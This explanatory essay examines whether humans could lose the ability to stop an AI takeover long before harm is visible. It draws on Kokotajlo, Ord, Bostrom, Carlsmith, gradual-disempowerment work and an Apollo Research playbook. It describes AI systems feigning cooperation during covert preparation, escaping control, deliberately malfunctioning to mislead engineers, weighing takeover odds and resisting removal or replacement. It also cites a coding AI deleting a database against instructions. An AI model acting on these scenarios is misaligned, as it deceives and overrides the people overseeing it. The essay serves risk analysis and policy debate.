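# Whether the point of no return with AI comes long before visible catastrophe

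## What the claim says and the terms it needs

In writing on AI risk, the point of no return is the time after which a specified group of people, using the means available to them, can no longer do much to prevent AI systems from taking control of the future from humans. Some researchers think this time could come years before the public sees any harm. Others expect people to still be able to intervene until late, perhaps until well after the trouble is obvious. A government's plan to wait for clear harm before acting can work only if intervention can still succeed at that stage.

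### Misalignment, superintelligence and takeover

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. Developers train a modern system by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging other behaviour, rather than writing its goals into it line by line, so its goals can differ from the ones they were trying to teach. For example, a programming assistant that is rewarded whenever its code passes a set of tests may learn to tamper with the tests. "Misaligned" has several technical meanings. In the sense relevant to arguments about takeover, according to *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), a misaligned system is one that optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world. Such a system need not be conscious to be a threat, though *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that many people suppose it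 must be.

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. Most arguments for catastrophe combine it with misalignment. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks arguments about AI risk into chains of steps, traces this combined argument through 12 speakers. The argument is that AI systems become vastly more capable than people and pursue goals that conflict with human welfare. Whatever those goals are, self-preservation and resources help to achieve them, so the systems seek both. Most possible sets of goals have no place for humans, so a capable enough system overrides or displaces humans. The argument doesn't specify when any of these steps happens, and it would stand whether the displacement took a week or thirty years.

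An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems, instead of people, decide what happens to humanity. Most readers will picture an overt takeover, in which AI systems openly use force or coercion, or refuse orders. The worry goes back at least to Alan Turing, who spoke in 1951 of thinking machines that might outstrip "our feeble powers". It remains unsettled how likely a takeover is. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking by misaligned AI poses a large existential risk (a risk of extinction or of permanent ruin) or that it poses none. Expert opinion still varied greatly in February 2026, when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would let them escape control.

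### The day it becomes too late

The usual reference for the point of no return is *The date of AI Takeover* (Kokotajlo, October 2020), a short post on LessWrong, a forum that has carried a good deal of the writing on AI risk. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who now heads the AI Futures Project and, as Lawfare reports, argues for delaying superintelligence. The post started from career advice. People who worried about AI wanted to know how many years remained, because a doctorate that only becomes useful in 2030 helps little if AI takes over in 2028. Kokotajlo answered that they should instead plan around "the day we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". That day might come years before the milestones that forecasters watch, such as a doubling of world output within four years, so economic growth could be a poor guide to it.

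The post's three examples use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do.

- A developer has a superhuman AGI in isolation and nobody knows how to align it, but rivals will soon build and release their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger.
- Many weaker AI systems spread through the economy, capabilities outrun safety techniques, and the money at stake creates too much political opposition to slowing down.
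- AI that is good at little except persuasion makes public debate so tribal that no one can get companies or governments to take the risk seriously.

In each of these cases, a small group of worried people fails to persuade others before any AI has overpowered anyone. The examples therefore give good reason to think that *advocates* could run out of time early, but less reason to think the same of a head of government, who could close a rival's laboratory without first convincing its owners.

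Kokotajlo credits the underlying idea to the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who had voiced it that March in a podcast interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020). Ord was explaining an estimate that humanity has a one-in-six chance of losing its long-term potential this century. Some of the harms in that estimate, above all climate change, arrive after a long delay. Ord dates such a catastrophe to the moment it becomes unavoidable, because he thinks we should be concerned with "the time when you can do something about it". In his asteroid example, the existential catastrophe happens at the last moment when people could still have launched a mission to deflect the asteroid or begun to store enough food, before anyone has died.

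### Four terms

The asteroid example also helps define some terms. Suppose the asteroid will strike in 2060, and a deflection mission takes ten years to build and fly. The *last effective date* is the latest date on which action by a given group would still probably work, here 2050. It is the point of no return written as a date. The *recognition date* is when those able to act come to believe in the danger, which for AI means believing that people are losing control. The *visible date* is when the harm is plain to the public. For the asteroid, that harm is the impact, and for AI it is economic, physical or political harm from the loss of control. The *gap* is the time from the last effective date to the visible date, here ten years.

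The claim is that, for AI, the gap between the point of no return and visible catastrophe is long. It could also be short, or negative if people could still regain control after the harm became visible.

The outcome depends on whether people recognize the danger before the last effective date, so a long gap does not by itself doom them. If astronomers convince governments in 2048, the mission flies and the ten-year gap does no damage, but if they succeed only in 2055, the asteroid hits. The length of the gap determines how far ahead of visible harm people would have to be convinced. If leaders believe only what they can see, they will recognize the danger no earlier than the visible date, and even a one-month gap would be enough to lose. They might survive a ten-year gap if tests or near misses can convince them.

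Ord leans towards the hopeful case. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord predicts that as AI and engineered pathogens mature there will be signs "impossible to ignore", including near misses, and that these will probably make people take the risks seriously. Ord's one-in-six estimate already allows for that response. For a world that mostly keeps ignoring such risks, of which AI is only one, the estimate is about one in three. Ord, whose remark Kokotajlo built on, therefore accepts that the moment for action comes before the disaster but still expects people to notice in time more often than not.

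### The ball and the net

A LessWrong user raised the main objection to the whole concept in the discussion beneath *The date of AI Takeover*, during the forum's review of its posts from 2020. The user agreed that people have to intervene before the outcome they want to prevent, but argued that a point of no return exists only relative to a set of possible interventions, so it is a mistake to treat it as a fact about the world.

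The critic's illustration is a ball of one kilogram in free fall. When does it become impossible to stop the ball from hitting the ground? The question has no answer until someone says what is available to stop it. Say it is a net that breaks above a certain momentum. The ball gains 9.8 metres per second of speed every second, so after *t* seconds its momentum is 9.8*t* kilogram-metres per second. A net that holds up to *X* can catch it until *t* = *X*/9.8. (The critic wrote of force, but the arithmetic is that of momentum.)

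A ball dropped from 122.5 metres lands after five seconds, ignoring air resistance. With a net that holds 19.6 units, the last effective moment comes at two seconds, which leaves a gap of three seconds before landing. With a net twice as strong, it comes at four seconds and the gap shrinks to one. A net that holds 49 units or more leaves no gap. The ball falls the same way each time, and only the net differs. The critic added that it would be odd to use the point of no return to decide how strong a net to buy, since the net's strength sets that point.

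Ord's asteroid has the same feature. None of the deflection methods Ord examined would work on an asteroid large enough to threaten extinction. With present technology, there is therefore no last effective date for deflecting one, though there may still be one for storing food.

Kokotajlo agreed with nearly all of this and replied that the definition was already consistent with it. The definition refers to a "we", which can be a group or even a single person with some influence over the future, and the point of no return is relative to that "we". Kokotajlo answered the suggestion that a pessimist should place most of the loss in the past by saying that the definition measures loss against the influence the group has *now*. Even if the group had far more influence five years ago, the point of no return comes when most of what little remains is gone.

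The critic also argued that worried people lose influence continuously. They lost some when OpenAI was founded, some in 1960 when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on alignment, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. The critic thought it would be surprising, and would need explaining, if all this reduced to one event at which everything went wrong. Kokotajlo concedes in a caveat near the end of his post that control might slip away over several years and may already have begun to, but the critic thought this point should be central.

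The critic seems to have the stronger argument here, and the problem is worse than the discussion suggested. If a group's influence halves every two years, it has lost half after two years, 90 per cent after 6.6 years and 99 per cent after 13.3, so the date can shift by more than a decade depending on how much loss counts as "mostly". If the group always measures from its present influence, as in Kokotajlo's reply, the date never arrives, because the 90 per cent mark is always 6.6 years away. A point of no return in this sense therefore requires a steep drop in influence rather than a steady decline, for instance when an AI system copies itself to computers that nobody can find.

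The last effective date can be defined as the last date on which action would still *probably* work. This definition avoids the receding date because it depends on the chance of success rather than on a share of present influence. But it gives no last effective date to a group that never had a 50% chance of preventing a takeover, and the advocates Kokotajlo had in mind may well be such a group.

In the same discussion, one participant pointed out that if "could" means only physical possibility, there is almost never a point of no return, since someone could always happen to type the source code of a safe superintelligence. The term has to be limited to means the group could actually find and use. Another participant observed that although people may have less influence over events each year, they also understand better where events are heading. That knowledge can offset some of the lost influence,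 so a group's chances need not fall steadily.

### Naming the group and the means

The policy literature is similarly loose with its usual term, "loss of control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses it to mean that advanced AI operates outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it to mean that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Whether a path is clear depends on what people know, while whether regaining control is too costly depends on what they would give up. A government willing to shut down every data centre on its territory and bear the economic damage could still have time to act after one unwilling to do so had run out.

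The definitions also cover cases without a hostile act. In *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human work. This is the purest example of the continuous drain, and the case where the point of no return is hardest to date. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people could lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

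"It will be too late by then" and "there will still be time" are incomplete claims unless they specify who could act and by what means. The engineers who run a model can switch it off until it has copied itself elsewhere. A legislature needs a majority and perhaps two years, and a protest movement may need ten. The last date on which action would work therefore differs between these groups, even though they face the same technology. Some people who appear to disagree about the gap between the point of no return and visible catastrophe may have different groups in mind.

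Some people think that even powerful governments could lose the ability to prevent a takeover years before anything looks wrong. This might happen because an AI already holds a decisive position but hasn't used it, because rivalry between companies or states has made stopping infeasible, or because societies no longer reason well enough to see the danger. A related idea is a "soft" point of no return, at which people could still switch AI off but no longer want to. Others expect AI to depend for a long time on human labour in power stations, mines and chip factories, and conclude that people would keep enough leverage to intervene late.

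Nobody has watched an AI takeover, so the evidence is indirect. Some of it is reasoning, in the form of theory, mathematical models, written scenarios, and comparisons with slow disasters in other fields. Some is observation, from crisis exercises, tests of AI systems, real incidents, the record of competition between developers, and experiments on persuasion. Engineers have also estimated how long machines would depend on people, and forecasters have put dates on the loss of control. Those dates call for some caution. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on superintelligence, say that nobody knows what the point of no return is or when it will come (quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site).

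## The argument that control can be lost while the economy looks healthy

Forecasters often measure the arrival of powerful AI by its effect on economic growth. The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra, for example, defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever it was profitable. Paul Christiano, another researcher in the field, described a slow transition as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. If growth and danger rose together, governments could act when growth began to climb. After his post on the point of no return, Kokotajlo wrote an essay against GDP as a metric, arguing that growth could come too late to serve as a warning.

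### Two effects with separate delays

AI capability would cause both faster growth and a loss of control. But the two effects may depend on different capabilities, and each follows the relevant capabilities after some delay. The time between the two effects is therefore the difference in when their capabilities arrive plus the difference in their delays.

Suppose that AI able to manipulate a government appears in 2030 and leads to the point of no return in 2031. AI cheap enough for mass automation appears in 2032 and takes five years to speed up growth, so growth speeds up in 2037, six years after the point of no return. If cheap automation had instead appeared in 2027 and taken three years, growth would have sped up in 2030, a year before the point of no return. The two dates need not coincide, so Kokotajlo puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects them to.

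Faster economic growth is not a harm, so the date it begins is different from the date catastrophe becomes visible. It matters here because it could serve as a warning. If Kokotajlo is right, people can't count on that warning, though other warnings might still reach them in time.

### Why control might go first

One reason control could be lost while the economy looks healthy is that new AI abilities tend to appear in very expensive systems and become cheap later. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to do many jobs for less than people charge, whereas a single system could be the power behind a political faction even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a government and a technology company requisition the country's main computing centres and build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. At 200 times the cost of a worker paid $50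 an hour, the AI replaces hardly anyone, but it is clever enough to convince the government that its safeguards are sufficient.

Economic growth may also lag behind the loss of control. Companies have to design new products and robots, test them, build factories and compete with established rivals. By contrast, Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, and Kokotajlo suspects that politics can move faster than war.

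A takeover might not require much political skill. In Kokotajlo's view, a misaligned AI wins if it can neutralize its opponents, because time is then on its side. When he wrote, he saw those opponents as a tiny group of researchers and bloggers whom powerful people already ignored. Plenty of respected people were saying that the group worried too much, and an AI would only have had to support those critics. This part of the argument is weaker now, because by July 2026, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, academics, leading AI companies and even governments were discussing loss of control. An AI would therefore have more people to reassure, though that could still be easier than rebuilding the world's factories.

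Secrecy could also keep growth low if superpowers in a cold war kept most of the best AI research off the market. Or research might advance faster than industry can adopt it, so that by the time one generation of inventions reaches the market, laboratories have built several more, including one that could quickly cause a loss of control.

Kokotajlo argues that with this many scenarios, at least one is more likely to come true. This inference is weaker than it looks, because he brainstormed only scenarios in which the point of no return comes before faster growth. Someone else could list as many in which cheap, narrow automation transforms the economy years before any AI can take power. Kokotajlo acknowledges that the point of no return might come at the same time as faster growth or years after it, and he labels the essay a strong opinion, lightly held. One of his own scenarios gives little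 support to a long delay, because if AI gains all the important skills together, growth speeds up shortly after the point of no return.

### The conquest precedent

Kokotajlo's main historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. World output was apparently still on the trend it had followed since antiquity. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from 1760, and growth rose sharply only around 1850. Kokotajlo thinks non-Western peoples could already do little to prevent Western dominance by 1700.

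A commenter replied that world figures don't show what was happening in the leading countries. Britain's population, a rough guide to the size of its economy in that period, grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. Even the earlier rate was very fast by historical standards. Kokotajlo agreed that the output of the most advanced countries is a better measure, and he came to see the precedent as weaker evidence that growth and control are disconnected. Spain fits his case better than Britain. Spanish forces conquered Mexico and the Philippines, yet Spain's population growth barely rose, from 0.11% a year before 1500 to 0.13% over the next two centuries.

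A more serious limit of the precedent is that the Aztecs knew almost at once that they had lost control of Mexico, because they had watched an army take their capital. Conquest came before rapid growth, so the example supports Kokotajlo on GDP, but it is little evidence on whether a loss of control could stay hidden for long.

GDP is also one of many economic signals. Kokotajlo agreed with a commenter that the share prices of AI companies would be a significantly better signal than GDP, though still not a great one. Investors can bid up a company years before its products change the economy.

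### Losing influence without a takeover

In most of Kokotajlo's scenarios, an AI or a group of people wins a contest for power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose influence without such a contest. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but mostly because these systems need human work. The influence people have through their work is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

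In the US, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century. Businesses make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because their work is useful. If AI does that work more cheaply, the money stops going to workers.

Governments depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse orders, and even a totalitarian ruler needs humans to staff the security services. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on AI profits to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue. Rentier states can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and they have less need to listen to everyone else. Norway is a counterexample because it stayed a democracy after becoming a large oil exporter, but its government still needs Norwegian teachers, police officers and soldiers, and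 a heavily automated state might not.

The argument about culture is similar. Harmful ideologies have always needed human followers, so those that ruined their communities tended to disappear with those communities. If AI systems can produce and spread ideas among themselves, that limit no longer applies.

People could see all this happening and still find it hard to stop. A company that insists on human oversight may lose to one that doesn't, and states face the same pressure from rival states. Workers and employers also have less reason to invest in skills that AI seems likely to replace, so human expertise can decline before automation is complete. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens who live on state payments have less leverage over the state and are more exposed to pressure from it.

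Output could keep rising while people lose control. Suppose workers receive 60 of every 100 units of output today, the economy then grows tenfold, and labour's share falls to 12%. Workers would then receive 120 of 1,000 units, twice as much as before. Wages might not provide a warning either. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow early in automation and collapse before it is complete. The harm would become plain if AI businesses outbid people for land and energy and made necessities unaffordable, but by then a strike might achieve nothing.

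Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, agree that permanent disempowerment could coexist with material prosperity, but they point out that delegating decisions to AI does not by itself show that disempowerment is permanent. People may keep the right to make decisions, the ability to replace an AI system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. By this test, a falling labour share is a reason for concern, but the point of no return comes only when no realistic way back remains, so a country could depend deeply on AI and still have time to reverse course.

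Better measurements would also make the process easier to see. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. These figures could change long before anyone went hungry. The loss of influence described in the paper is hidden mainly from people who look only at output and living standards.

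### Damage that accumulates

Some accounts of slow loss do not involve a healthy economy. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, which a superintelligence causes abruptly, with "accumulative" ones. In the accumulative kind, many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover, until a trigger sets off an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and both democracies and dictatorships practise mass surveillance. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread among people who no longer trust what they see or hear, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

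The public in this scenario sees a great deal of harm before the blackout, but each problem looks survivable by itself, and people don't recognize how fragile the problems together have made society. A government that waited for visible harm might still have treated unemployment, fraud and hacking as unrelated problems for different ministries when it saw them.

The argument is weakest on irreversibility. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity by saying that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a regional crisis that quickly became global. But economies recovered from the pandemic, so the example shows that a shock can spread quickly but not that its effects would be irreversible. Kasirzadeh also leaves open where the critical thresholds lie and which early signals would reveal them, so the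 account offers no way yet to estimate the last date when action would still be effective.

### What the economic figures show so far

AI has become far more capable since Kokotajlo wrote, so the claim that capability can rise before economic growth does can now be partly tested. The most detailed figures here are from 2024 and appear in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Most used it infrequently, so it was involved in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range imply that people were about 25% more productive during the hours they used AI,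 so the total gain was small mainly because they used it so little.

As of April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor reported substantial job losses from AI in a few occupations, such as copywriting and translation. In many others, trials showed that AI helped professionals modestly and mostly did not replace them.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, by Narayanan and Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), discusses another writer who concludes that the macroeconomic data so far are what one would expect from a "normal" general-purpose technology. He is far more pessimistic about the risks. He points to cyberattacks and biological threats, expects AI to become dangerous quickly in many new areas, and thinks this justifies extraordinary measures, including restrictions on what companies can release. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree about the measures and prefer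 to make society more resilient.

If that writer is right, dangerous abilities are growing while the national figures look normal, as Kokotajlo said could happen. It doesn't follow that anyone is losing control. Electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, and it didn't lead to a loss of control. Normal growth figures are poor evidence for either side, because they are to be expected whether the point of no return is two years away, forty years away or never coming.

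### Does slow adoption also delay the danger?

One possible reply to Kokotajlo draws on Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that a new AI method affects society only after developers have turned it into products, people have started using them, and organizations have adapted. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Safety concerns slow adoption further. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

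On this view, the risks and benefits of AI come mainly from deploying it rather than developing it. The two authors also distinguish capability from power, in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes. A highly capable AI system may still have no authority, money or access until somebody provides them. If AI can gain power only as people adopt it, the slow adoption that delays growth will also delay the loss of control.

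This is a fairly good argument against gradual disempowerment. People who use AI for a few per cent of their working hours are still doing the work, so employers, tax offices and armies need them. If that dependence takes decades to disappear, voters will have that long to respond.

It works less well against a political takeover. In the earlier example, suppose mass automation takes 20 years to affect growth instead of five. Faster growth now arrives in 2052. If AI can gain power only through the same offices and factories, and this also takes 20 years, the point of no return moves from 2031 to 2050. But an AI that manipulates a government may need only one customer. The point of no return then stays in 2031, and slow adoption has lengthened the interval before faster growth from six years to 21. (Such an AI would still depend on people for electricity and computer chips, which may leave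 room for late intervention.)

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) distinguishes deployment, which can put a new ability in front of hundreds of millions of people almost instantly, from diffusion, which depends on how much people use it and for what. The paper draws this distinction for a different purpose, but it helps explain how control could be lost while the economy looks healthy. Almost a year after "thinking" models were released in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. That is too few to transform an economy, but a danger that requires only a handful of users could arrive on the day of release.

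The authors do not base their case for safety mainly on slow adoption. They say in the guide that their economic and safety arguments are largely different. Their safety argument is that people can control AI systems even without aligning them, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard. A reader who is reassured about takeover by slow adoption alone is relying on the economic argument for a conclusion it was not meant to support.

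Their reply may also fail if AI speeds up AI research. They expect outside limits, such as regulation and the need for real-world experiments, to hold back even a system that improves its own design, though they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if this happens. An AI company can use its own models for research without persuading a hospital to adopt them or rebuilding a factory, so adoption inside the company could be rapid while the national average stays low. Tracking what AI systems are allowed to do inside AI companies, ministries and armed forces would therefore give better early warning than counting how many people in the country use a chatbot.

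## Whether the irreversible step is gaining power or using it

Suppose an audit found that an AI system in a defence ministry had enough access to seize control of the country, but had so far done only what officials asked. Some writers would say the audit came too late, because the AI could already win. Others would tell officials to take the access away, since the AI might doubt its chances, might not want to fight, or might be gone before it acted. The point of no return could come years before any attack if power alone decides the outcome, but it comes much later if people can take back power that an AI hasn't used.

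### Hidden preparation and open attack

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes the best-known case for the view that power decides the outcome. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, summarizes its takeover scenario in *Superintelligence 8*. Researchers build an AI that gets better at improving itself until it does most of that work and its abilities grow explosively. In the covert preparation phase, the AI makes a long-term plan, pretends to be nice and, if need be, escapes from human control. In the last phase, overt implementation, it carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition.

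Bostrom calls an AI's switch from good behaviour to open attack the *treacherous turn*. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* excerpts the passage that introduces the term. In Bostrom's scenario, driverless trucks and military drones have occasional accidents. Smarter versions have fewer, so people conclude, from good data, that smarter AI is safer. A research group then tests a promising general AI in an isolated environment, finds it cooperative, and lets it out. But an AI too weak to get its way has reason to cooperate whatever its goals are, so the researchers can't infer from its record what it will do once it is strong.

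Some versions of the turn would be even harder to foresee. An AI might malfunction on purpose, in a way that teaches engineers a false lesson and leads them to trust a successor with similar goals. Or an AI might have no concealed intentions while it is still weak, so a test for them would find nothing. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. It does good work until it realizes that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would be more effective.

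Bostrom puts the threshold at a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough technological and other advantages "to achieve complete world domination". He writes that once an AI has this advantage, any attempt to stop it will fail. Until then, it may conceal its intentions.

This sequence supports a long gap less than it appears to. An AI needs to hide only while discovery could still hurt it, so for much of the covert phase people could stop it if they knew. Once they can't, it has less reason to wait. Suppose the preparation takes three years and the AI attacks a month after it becomes able to win. A government that could see the preparation would have until a month before the attack to stop it. For a government that couldn't, the last realistic chance may have been the decision to release the AI, about three years before the attack. The gap in this example is long mostly because people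 can't see what the AI is doing.

An AI might still wait after it could win, for instance because it needs people to run power stations until robots can replace them, as in the AI 2027 scenario. It might also simply want to be surer. According to MIRI's *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?*, a superintelligence would avoid causing concern until it was confident that a first strike would succeed. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence.)

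Intelligence alone may also not be enough. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale asks what materials each route to dominance needs and how long someone would have to control a superintelligence to complete it. He calls this period the breakout time. If a plan takes 90 days and officials need 20 days to cut the AI off, they can start as late as day 70. If the plan takes five days, they must start 15 days before the AI is capable of it. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Grace quotes in *Superintelligence 8*, doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a similar gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence among humans to a man among mice, and Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant among mice.

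### Handing over the keys

Bostrom's AI has to hide its plans, but *Takeover Not Required* (2025) describes how an AI could reach a similar position openly. MIRI published the essay, which represents only its author's views. The author expects people to give AI control of infrastructure and much of the economy "willingly and enthusiastically" because it works.

Companies connect the best AI they can get to anything it might improve. An AI able to threaten humanity would be among the best available, so by the time it became dangerous it would probably already be running important systems. As in gradual disempowerment, careful users would lose out to careless ones. In the author's example, one investment firm studies each recommendation from its trading AI, while a rival with an equally good AI follows every recommendation without checking it, makes hundreds or thousands more trades a day,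 and earns far more.

Taking the power back then becomes harmful. If a hospital saves 100 lives a week, and AI raises that to 200, removing the AI means 100 more deaths a week, even though the hospital would only be returning to its old standard. Each improvement in the AI increases the harm of removing it. People could still physically shut AI down, but the author thinks it is a mistake to expect them to. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting all electric power for two minutes as a tribute. Critics warned of lost output and deaths, and the country settled for voluntarily dimming lights for one minute.

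The Edison story is weak evidence about emergencies, since nobody thought the blackout would save lives. Governments shut down large parts of their economies in 2020 because they believed in the danger. The essay argues more convincingly that this belief would be hard to create. Superintelligence has no clear boundary, so there will always be reasonable-sounding experts who consider one more step safe. A government that weighs costs will shut AI down only if its estimate of the chance of disaster, multiplied by the size of the disaster, exceeds the cost of the shutdown. If that cost grows tenfold, the government must think the disaster ten times as likely before it will act.

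### What makes the loss irreversible

Three claims about an AI are distinct: that it could win if it tried, that it will try, and that people can no longer stop it from trying.

People pass the point of no return when an AI could take over and they can no longer stop it from trying. They have then lost their influence over the outcome, even if the AI never attacks, because whether catastrophe follows depends on whether it chooses to try. An AI that will try but can't win may do a great deal of damage, but it won't take over. If an AI could win but people can still stop it, they may remove it before it tries, and it may never try at all.

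Bostrom's remark that any attempt to stop a dominant AI will fail assumes that the AI resists. An AI that could win is unstoppable if it notices the attempt and fights back, but if it would let officials withdraw its access, they are still in control, however strong it is. So the disagreement is largely about how an AI would respond when people tried to take its power away, which is a separate question from whether it would attack unprovoked.

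Bostrom's historical example involves power that its holder never used. *Superintelligent takeover*, a Dialogue Review article based on Bostrom's book, recounts that the United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949. The mathematician John von Neumann and, at times, the philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured a preventive war against the Soviet Union. The US instead proposed international control of nuclear technology in 1946, which Stalin rejected, and the monopoly ended when the Soviets built their own bomb. The article suggests that an AI would be less restrained, because it might accept gambles that a state would refuse, would have no internal factions, and might be able to disarm its rivals without loss of life.

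But the US may never have had a decisive advantage. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so the loss of a few cities might not have crippled it. People still disagree about this decades later, even though the archives are open. An AI would find it harder to judge whether it could beat the world, because there would be no precedent.

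### Why an AI might hold back

That uncertainty matters because an AI that could well fail to take over has to consider how bad failure would be. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates having an option to seize power from having an incentive to use it. To have that incentive, the AI must be able to plan, care about results far enough ahead, and prefer its best way of going rogue to its best peaceful alternative. In an earlier essay, *A Framework for Thinking About AI Power-Seeking*, he argues that the classic case for danger relies heavily on AIs being able to take over very easily.

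Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to an AI, a failed one 0, and its best peaceful option 0.7. If the AI maximizes expected value, it will attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 70%. Better security that cuts the chance from 90% to 60% would prevent the attempt, even though the AI would still be more likely than not to succeed. If the chance were 99%, the peaceful option would have to be worth at least 0.99 to prevent the attempt.

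Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence would have a decisive advantage if capabilities rose extremely fast. He doesn't think this is obvious, because slightly weaker AIs would already have been strengthening security and rival projects would have powerful AIs of their own. Paul Christiano argued in the *Superintelligence 7* discussion that a team with a billion-dollar budget that became 1,000 times more productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He thought an economically dominant firm was significantly more likely to have its assets confiscated than to steal everyone else's, though he agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes could produce a decisive advantage.

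These checks work less well if they rely on other AIs. Carlsmith warns that the situation would look dire if the AIs joined forces or if each stopped taking instructions from people.

Matthew Barnett, commenting on Carlsmith's framework, observed that people with different values live side by side without constantly attempting violent takeovers. This is a fair reply to the claim that different goals must lead to war. But Barnett also thinks AIs could lawfully accumulate almost all the wealth. He regards this outcome as much better than a violent takeover, though it would still be a form of gradual disempowerment.

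An AI also has limited time to act if its developer plans to replace it. *A “weak” AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover* describes how this deadline could help people. If a weak AI expects its successors to achieve nothing it values, it may attempt a takeover early despite poor odds, which could alert people to the danger. But if it expects a successor to share some of its goals, it may prefer to avoid attention. Replacing a model therefore removes the danger only if the next one has different goals.

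### Living with a state of vulnerability

In November 2025, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, published a playbook for governments on loss of control. They define a *state of vulnerability* as one in which an AI system has, or could get without human help, enough capability and access to cause loss of control once something triggers it. Access includes resources, affordances and permissions. An affordance is a means of acting, such as a connection to a social media site, and a permission is the authority to use it in a certain way, such as to publish posts and not only read them.

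People can create this state themselves if misjudgement or competitive pressure leads them to give AI broad access to military systems or infrastructure, much as the MIRI essay expects. An AI can also create it by getting around its restrictions. Safety engineers similarly distinguish danger from disaster. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes a hazard as a state of a system that can lead to a loss, and a loss as the harm itself.

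Stix and colleagues name two kinds of trigger, misalignment and "pure malfunction", which is an error in a system whose goals are fine. Their example of malfunction is a rare string of text that made early language models give bizarre answers. When asked what the string meant, a model explained the word "distribute" instead.

What a trigger leads to matters as much as whether one occurs. The playbook sorts failures into three degrees:

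- *Deviation* is minor and easy to contain, as when a coding AI wiped a company's database against instructions.
- *Bounded loss of control* does great damage, but people can eventually contain it, perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, as with human extinction.

Stix and colleagues put the upper limit of deviation at about $1.4 billion of damage, adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, only 12 of them concrete enough to estimate economic damage. Of those 12, eight were bounded and four were strict. These counts reflect what people write about, so they can't serve as probabilities. Since the playbook's "loss of control" covers both bounded and strict cases, a trigger could cause a catastrophe from which people still recover. A permanent takeover probably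 takes sustained effort, so a random malfunction seems more likely to cause the bounded kind.

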